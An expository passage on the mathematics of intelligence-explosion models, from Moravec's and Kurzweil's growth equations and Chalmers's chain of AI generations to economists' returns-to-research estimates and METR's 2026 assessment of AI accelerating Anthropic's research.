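dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at time zero

The solution is

x = (n/(n − t))^n

which is singular at t = n. As the exponent falls to 1, n grows without limit and the curve becomes e^t.

x reaches 2^n at t = n/2, halfway to the singularity. With an exponent of 1.01, n is 100, so x has doubled 100 times by then, to about 10^30. Any limit on x below that would end the growth before the halfway point.

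In both sets of notes, Moravec explores which assumptions make the equations singular. He doesn't claim in either that real computers will become infinitely fast.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil objected to the singularity itself in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. According to Ord, he thought a different equation more plausible:

dA/dt = kA log A

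Here A is capability again, and the equation is Ord's example of super-exponential growth with no singularity. One way to justify it is to let A be the number of researchers and suppose that each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A, so it rises as the community grows. Ord proposed this reasoning before discovering that Kurzweil had already used it.

To solve the equation, let L = log A. The growth rate of A is dL/dt, so the equation becomes dL/dt = kL, and the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. If A₀ is the starting level, then

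log A = (log A₀)e^(kt), or A = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is a double exponential, because time appears in an exponent inside another exponent. It is finite at every finite time. Capability must start above 1 to grow, because the logarithm is zero at A = 1. The choice of unit therefore matters, which is not true of the exponential. Moravec also studied dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which is Kurzweil's equation with k = 1 and capability measured in units of e, about 2.72.

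The table shows how long an exponential, a double exponential and a p = 2 hyperbola each take to multiply their starting level by a given factor. All three start at the same level and the same growth rate, which for Kurzweil's equation means k = 1 and A₀ = e.

| Multiple of starting level | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
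| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.999 |
| 10^6 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.999999 |
| 10^12 | 27.6 | 3.4 | just under 1 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.4 | just under 1 |

If the unit of time is ten years, a million-fold rise takes 138 years on the exponential, 27 on Kurzweil's curve and almost exactly ten on the hyperbola. Most people would still call Kurzweil's curve an intelligence explosion.

Ord reports that Kurzweil also thought the long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* gives some support for acceleration. It covers six historical series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. Statistical tests rejected a plain exponential for all six, but the data were consistent with faster growth in which doubling times shrink.

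But doubling times shrink on both Kurzweil's curve and a hyperbola, so shrinking doubling times alone cannot distinguish the two. In the example above, the fourteenth doubling on Kurzweil's curve takes about 7 per cent less time than the thirteenth. On a hyperbola with p = 1.1, every doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. On Kurzweil's curve this percentage reduction gets smaller with each doubling, which would be hard to detect in noisy data covering a limited range.

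Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Moravec solved his own version of this case, with the factor (1 + log x)², and got x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which is singular at t = 1. Raising the factor to any power above 1 also produces a singularity, just as raising x to any power above 1 does. Leaving the factor at the first power and multiplying it by a slower-growing logarithmic factor gives a triple exponential with no singularity. Ord later found the same threshold in his stepwise model.

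Kurzweil preferred A log A mainly because he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a good reason to doubt that any singular law can hold all the way to t*, but it doesn't favour A log A over a hyperbola at lower levels. A finite world can presumably hold only so much knowledge, and a double exponential also exceeds any such limit in finite time. If the limit were 10^100 times the starting level, the hyperbola in the table would have to fail just before t = 1, and Kurzweil's curve by t = 5.4.

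## Chalmers and Hutter: a finite chain of successors and an infinite speed-up

The infinity that troubled Kurzweil plays no part in the best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers published it in 2010, and its conclusion is only that machines will become far more intelligent than people. He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

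1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build a successor.

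Two arguments support premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one on a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to do it much faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that evolution may almost never produce intelligence, and that anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it had.

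Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify, but brain emulation may not, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent than the original.

### From AI+ to AI++

The explosion is in premise 3, which Chalmers supports with a chain of machines in which each step is a generation. AI₁, the first AI+, exceeds its creator, AI₀, in intelligence by δ, and every later machine must exceed its own creator by at least δ.

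Chalmers assumes that, for every n, an AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ unless a defeater intervenes. Taken literally, this gives an endless sequence. But AI++ is only a finite distance away, and he allows that the assumption needs to hold for only a limited number of generations, such as 100, if that many increases of δ are enough to reach it.

The chain relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent machine is always better at designing intelligent machines, by at least the same proportion. For example, if one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

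Chalmers counts the generations by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. A hundredfold rise takes 49 generations if each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and 463 if each is 1 per cent more intelligent. Reaching AI++ within 100 generations requires each machine to improve on the last by at least 4.7 per cent.

The proportionality thesis covers the size of each gain but not the time it takes. If every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential and there is no t*. "Soon after" depends on a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

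Chalmers does describe one case with infinitely many generations. Suppose each machine can design, in two subjective years, another that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four objective years, as in Yudkowsky's halving series, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level. The 49th generation is the first to be at least a hundred times as intelligent as the original machine. It arrives about 0.2 microseconds before the four years end, on hardware 560 trillion times as fast as the original.

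A hundredfold rise doesn't require such speeds. If machines stopped getting faster after ten doublings, each later generation would take about 17 hours. The 49th generation would arrive just under four weeks after the four years ended.

Chalmers regards this infinite case as a singularity in the strict sense, and thinks the laws of physics rule it out. In his 2012 reply, he recalls being fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point, and admits to a little disappointment that later discussions had moved away from that idea.

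Chalmers's argument also works without a single scale of intelligence. It needs one capacity that systems can use to build successors with more of it, such as programming ability, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises with the first. If scientific reasoning reaches the desired level only after programming ability has risen a thousandfold, then at a 10 per cent gain per generation the chain takes 73 generations instead of 49.

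### Gains that add up to a ceiling

A chain of ever better machines can continue forever without coming near AI++. Walsh (2016) gives an example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If a system improves itself by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, the gains never add up to more than 1, so a system that starts at an intelligence of 1 stays below 2 even if it improves forever.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but not runaway growth. In his experience, most AI systems are easy to improve at first and then very hard. He also cited the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that understanding natural systems more deeply requires more and more specialised knowledge. Even Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), includes the expectation that improvements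 will become rarer and smaller once the easy discoveries run out.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) called Chalmers's 2010 argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one", will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every machine in the chain must exceed its creator by at least δ.

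That answer is correct, but it moves the dispute to whether anyone can build machines that satisfy the definition. Chalmers accepts that critics may question whether each machine could produce the next. In his original article, he had raised the possibility of gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If the gains kept halving in this way, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

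The outcome depends largely on how quickly the gains shrink. In the table below, the first gain is always 10 per cent, and each later percentage gain is smaller than the previous one by the proportion shown.

| Shrinkage of the gain per generation | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49 |
| 1% | About 17,300 | 65 |
| 2% | About 132 | 144 |
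| 5% | About 7 | Never |
| 50% | About 1.21 | Never |

Intelligence has a ceiling in every case in this table where the gains shrink. With 1 per cent shrinkage, the ceiling is so high that intelligence still rises a hundredfold after 65 generations. A critic therefore has to show that the sum of the gains is too small, not just that it is finite.

An unlimited sum doesn't guarantee success either. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any finite number, but a chain that starts at 1 and grows by those amounts needs about 1.5 × 10^43 generations to reach 100.

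Chalmers expects the gains to hold up because more intelligent systems would find new methods instead of refining an old one. A designer who makes only small changes can get stuck at a design that no small change improves. A better designer may see a promising design that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping".

Chalmers thinks speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++, even if our algorithms are already close to the best possible. His example is a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. An artificial team of the same size would have to work about 160 million times faster to match this, which is just over 27 doublings of speed.

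### Speed without greater intelligence

Such a team would do an enormous amount of work, but it is less clear that it would be more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time. He thinks physics will probably prevent one, although converting the whole planet into the most efficient possible computer would be a reasonable approximation.

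Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs, which he calls insiders, living in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, they notice no change within that world. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow down.

Outsiders (ordinary humans) see the opposite. For a while they can record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. Eventually their equipment can't keep up, and they can monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. The insiders also have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. So a speed explosion could occur without either group observing an intelligence explosion.

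Chalmers thought both groups would probably notice more than this. Some processes in the insiders' world would probably not accelerate, so the insiders could compare themselves with those, and new algorithms would produce differences in quality as well as speed. Hutter's analysis supports the first point. If only the thinkers speed up, they have more time to consider each observation, so their decisions should improve. He adds that there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

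Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player with a perfect strategy cannot improve, even on a faster computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but searching every line of play to find it is impractical. Hutter helped develop a general measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one and averages an agent's performance over all possible environments. The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can run it exactly, so real machines could approach the maximum forever without reaching it.

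Changing the scale can make bounded progress look explosive. Hutter supposes that a perfect chess player has intelligence I = 1 and that the best program at time t has I = t, so intelligence rises steadily to its maximum at t = 1. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), their score is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a perfect player is not infinitely more intelligent than a nearly perfect one.

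The same change turns the converging series into a doubling series. If I starts at zero, gains of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 raise it to 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. On the new scale, which starts at 1, these levels are 2, 4 and 8. If I is the proportion of problems that a machine solves, the new score is the average number of problems it attempts for each failure, which is a sensible thing to measure. Unlike a logarithm, this scale can create a singularity, because it maps a finite range onto an infinite one.

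Chalmers recognised that rescaling the measure of intelligence could make his argument fail, and limited the argument to measures that match ordinary intuitions about intelligence. Without some agreement about the measure, "proportionate" gains have no fixed meaning.

### The same history on two clocks

Computing speed is easier to measure. Hutter observes that if it grows hyperbolically, an infinite subjective future can fit into a finite period of real time, as the p = 2 example shows.

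Let V be a machine's speed compared with its starting speed, so that V = 1/(1 − t), with t in years on an outside clock. During a short interval dt, the machine completes V dt of its own time. Adding up these intervals gives the machine time τ:

τ = ∫ V dt = −log(1 − t)

As t approaches 1, τ grows without limit. Rearranging the equation gives V = e^τ, so speed grows exponentially on the machine's clock, doubling every 0.69 machine years. This is ordinary Moore's law continuing forever, with no date at which speed becomes infinite. On the outside clock, all of this growth happens before t* = 1.

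Little machine time passes until t* is extremely close. One second before t*, the machine runs about 32 million times as fast as at the start, but its clock shows only 17 years. For that clock to reach 100 years, the growth law must hold until about 10^−36 seconds before t*.

The exponent p determines whether the machine's history is endless in machine time τ. If its speed V grows in outside time t as dV/dt = V^p, then dV/dτ = V^(p−1), because each unit of outside time contains V units of machine time. The table uses a starting speed of 1.

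| Exponent p on the outside clock | t* on the outside clock | Growth on the machine clock | Machine time before t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | Quadratic | Infinite |
| 2 | 1 | Exponential | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.5 | Hyperbolic | 1 |

If the exponent p is above 1 and at most 2, measuring time on the machine's own clock removes the singularity. Above 2, growth is so fast that the singularity comes after a finite time on both clocks. With p = 3, only one year passes on the machine's clock before t*.

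If a physical limit stopped the machine's speed from rising, the singular law would no longer hold, but the machine would keep running and would go on to gain more time than it had gained under that law. In the p = 2 example, suppose speed stops rising at a million times its starting value, 32 seconds before t*. At that moment the machine's clock shows 13.8 years. The machine continues past t*, and its clock gains another million years in every outside year after that.

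### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the finite forecasts too. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human-level general intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Dropping the infinity would remove only the last three days of that forecast, and Thorstad's objections would still apply to the thousandfold rise.

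Thorstad argues that such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that the available evidence is against it because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

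Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If programmers can speed up the steps that take nine tenths of an algorithm's running time but not the rest, they can make it at most ten times as fast. For a thousandfold speed-up, the steps they can't improve must take no more than a thousandth of the original running time.

Thorstad also examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average human and suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers.

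Walsh had similarly objected that getting better at a task such as recognising speech does not make a system better at improving its own learning algorithm. Basing the argument on programming ability instead of intelligence partly avoids this problem, but evidence is still lacking. A chain whose gains shrink by 1 per cent per generation eventually rises more than a hundredfold, while one whose gains shrink by 5 per cent never does. We cannot tell from one early comparison which is more realistic.

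Thorstad's evidence about performance is less convincing. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in a chess or Go rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a given opponent. The other three tasks may be better evidence, but only if their scales measure intelligence more closely.

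His history of Moore's law also leaves the main question open. Research productivity fell, but progress continued because the research effort grew. In a self-improvement loop, better AI could supply that additional effort. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer the sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*, partly with a mathematical model of the conditions under which such strong growth would occur.

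When the paper was announced, one reader objected that identical AI researchers would all share the same blind spots. One author replied that a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less able candidates, whereas copies of a talented engineer are all as able as the original and can retrain and develop new ideas. The reader agreed that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that.

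Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version. They argue that the case for it is considerably stronger and the objections to it much less compelling. This seems the better reply to Thorstad, because his objections get stronger as the required rise gets larger, and he accepts that diminishing research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

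How large a rise in intelligence would matter depends partly on how an explosion is defined. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum for an explosion at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or about seven to ten doublings. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described Good's thesis as a process that could continue until machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. He thought the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to produce better hardware or algorithms. By his standard, the explosion would still matter if returns eventually fell to zero, provided that machines had already far surpassed humans.

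## The economists' model of automated AI research

Economists have tried to measure the return on reinvestment that Yudkowsky thought was the key issue. Their usual starting point is an equation for human research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same number of researchers adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls.

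When β is above zero, steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers. L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When growth is steady, cumulative input doubles as often as annual input. If r is 1, technology triples each year only if research input also triples each year.

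### Letting software do the research

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. Let C be compute, meaning the computing power available for research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research each unit of compute can do. The research workforce is then

L = CA

Doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. This is similar to Kremer's loop of people and ideas, except that the extra researchers are copies of software. Substituting CA for L in Jones's equation gives

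dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent p, so his figures are not comparable with estimates of λ/β. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, returns to research (λ/β) are 2 but Ord's r is 1.25.

The value of r determines whether the model has a singularity, but how fast progress accelerates also depends on λ. Times in the table are multiples of the time the first doubling of efficiency takes.

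| r | λ | Exponent p | Time for 20 doublings | t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 51 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.167 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling takes a month, a million-fold gain in efficiency takes about a year with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, and a little over four years with r = 0.8. Only the first case has a singularity, but both would transform AI. The steps in this table are doublings, not generations.

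Because A measures efficiency, Ord thinks "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a better name for what the model describes. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives a reason to think the model may instead be too optimistic. According to the paper, the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Running more copies of an AI helps only with the tasks it can already do.

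### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists had already distinguished growth that accelerates forever from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) examined how AI might affect the growth of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek set out the distinction in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit over time, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

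For an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), the integral test separates Type I from Type II explosions. A Type I explosion requires the growth rate, f(A)/A, to rise without limit while the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite. A Type II explosion requires that integral to be finite. Kurzweil's double exponential is Type I, and the hyperbola is Type II. A power law, with f(A) proportional to A^p, can never be Type I, because its growth rate rises only when p exceeds 1, and every such p produces a singularity. Modeling the loop with a power law therefore rules out a Type I explosion regardless of the data.

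Type I growth can arise in a simple economy. Suppose machines do all the work, so output is technology times capital, AK, and people invest a constant share of it in more machines. The growth rate of capital is then proportional to A. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year for reasons outside the model, the growth rate of capital doubles every 35 years. Capital that starts out growing at 5 per cent a year would be about 8.6 million times as large after a century, compared with 148 times if growth had stayed at 5 per cent. It would still be finite then and at every later date.

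The outcome changes if the machines also do the research. Suppose, to begin with, that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of machines:

dA/dt = aK

dK/dt = sAK

Here a and s are constants. These are Solomonoff's two equations, with technology in place of his research community and capital in place of computing power per dollar, so the explosion is Type II.

Making ideas harder to find doesn't prevent a finite-time explosion. With dA/dt = aK^λ A^(1−β), dividing this equation by the one for capital accumulation shows that, for any positive λ and β, technology eventually follows the growth equation with p = 2. Capital accumulates fast enough to make up for any fixed β. This result assumes that production can expand forever by adding only machines, which is unrealistic because production also needs land, energy and raw materials.

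According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Aghion and colleagues also modelled Good's argument by letting a machine's capability feed back into its own growth. In that model, capability becomes infinite in finite time only if returns are increasing. In their introduction, they described the work as speculation intended to help shape a research agenda, so the infinite result is not a forecast.

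### Estimating the returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether software improvements could drive the loop without any increase in computing power. They imagine an AI system that can handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to training the next system. They argue that soon after such a system exists, its owner could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would speed up immediately, but whether it would continue to accelerate depends on r.

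The economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If growth has been steady, the ratio of the two rates equals λ/β, so they don't need to measure separately how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how much harder ideas become to find. They measure software progress with evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1, so they think the first fully automated developers could produce far more advanced AI within months.

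The word "probably" is needed because the available measurements allow a wide range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient each year, along with estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain by the logarithm of the yearly staff growth gives the values of r below. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

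| Annual gain in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The estimates range from 0.37 to 3.32, and the threshold is well inside that range. They also measure different things, since some leave out everything after pretraining.

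Counting only people probably makes r look too high, because the growing number of researchers also had more computers to work with each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If some of the progress came from extra computing power, researchers with a fixed supply of it would achieve less than the historical ratio suggests.

### Experiments on a fixed supply of computers

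Eth and Davidson treat limited compute for experiments as one of two major obstacles to a software explosion. The other is the time it takes to train each new system. AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, and a laboratory with a million artificial researchers but the same number of chips can't run many more experiments than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists training data and compute for experiments among the limits that could slow software progress.

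A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort combines labour and experiments, with a weight of α on labour and 1 − α on experiments. A 1 per cent rise in labour then raises research effort by α per cent. If the quantity of experiments is fixed, the exponent on efficiency falls from 1 + λ − β to

1 + αλ − β

The software loop now accelerates only if r is greater than 1/α. If labour has half the weight, r must exceed 2. If it has a third, r must exceed 3, which is near the top of the range in the table.

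Cunningham and colleagues explain that when a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its weight. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, though the share for research as a whole may differ. They also cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for experiments rather than final training runs.

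Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the number of experiments rises with A, as the number of researchers does, and the condition returns to r > 1.

That works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that shrink as software improves. It may fail if they have to test ideas at close to the full size of the best models. This is of some concern because the table shows that pretraining efficiency has improved more slowly for small models than for frontier ones, which suggests that the benefits of some advances appear only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The objection therefore casts doubt on r > 1 as a test of whether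 software can accelerate on its own, but it doesn't establish the right threshold.

### Several loops at once

A laboratory with a profitable product can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes AI more capable. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of growth with networks of such loops and applied it to AI.

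Their test uses a matrix, a table showing how strongly each quantity affects the growth of the others. Suppose an economy has two growing quantities, software efficiency and compute, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so r = 0.7. Suppose also that a 1 per cent rise in either quantity raises spending on new compute by 0.4 per cent. The entries below show how much such a rise speeds up additions to each quantity.

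| | 1% more efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual addition to efficiency | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Annual addition to compute | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Neither loop can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 and 0.4 are both below 1, but the two together can. Suppose efficiency rises by 7 per cent and compute by 4 per cent. The annual addition to efficiency then rises by 0.7 × (7 + 4), or 7.7 per cent, and the annual addition to compute rises by 0.4 × (7 + 4), or 4.4 per cent. Each addition has risen 1.1 times as much as the quantity it adds to, so the percentage growth rates rise too. This factor of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when the eigenvalue is above 1.

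If these strengths never changed, the economy in the example would have a singularity. Efficiency would eventually follow the growth equation with p of about 1.08. So an r below 1 rules out a software explosion only if compute is fixed. But the economic loop is slower, because companies have to build chip factories, data centres and power stations before they can turn new revenue into new compute.

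### How strong is the loop today?

Present-day AI does only part of the research, so L = CA doesn't yet hold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the software loop into three links that somebody could measure:

- how much a 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises software efficiency, which is r;
- how much a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the capability of AI models;
- how much a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort.

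Multiplying the three links gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The economists call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. With fully automated research and L = CA, the product of the second and third links is 1, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again r > 1.

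They set r to 1, since both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. A rough calculation, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, puts the increase at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about half.

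The strength of the loop would therefore be about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration, but they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future, and they note that the link from capability to research effort has been getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough. The 9 per cent figure is especially weak because it depends on what engineers believe about their own productivity, and the value of r assumes steady growth. That assumption may already be out of date, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

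Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, puts the loop much further from the threshold. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength the same way, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which the company's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also cites Anthropic's figures, in which AI leads or collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completes none autonomously. These figures support his view that full automation is some way off, but AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it.

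A loop weaker than 1 still raises the pace. Suppose outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate and the strength of the loop is s. Each gain in efficiency produces a further gain s times as large, then another s² times as large, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

With s = 0.6, efficiency eventually grows 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. With Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, it grows only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. In both cases, the growth rate rises to the higher level and then stays constant.

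### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. In a note on his paper, METR (2026) explains that it studies self-improvement to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. It later looked for direct evidence inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

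In a report published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

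METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI was still mainly assisting human researchers. Employees thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

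Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow.

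The finding still counts against Naam's low estimate. If 80 per cent of a doubling in pace comes from AI, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose efficiency had been tripling each year, training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the two contribute equally to capability. Efficiency would then have to grow about 2.9 times as fast as before to produce the overall speed-up. A loop whose growth had settled at that pace would have a strength of about 0.65, close to the value from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

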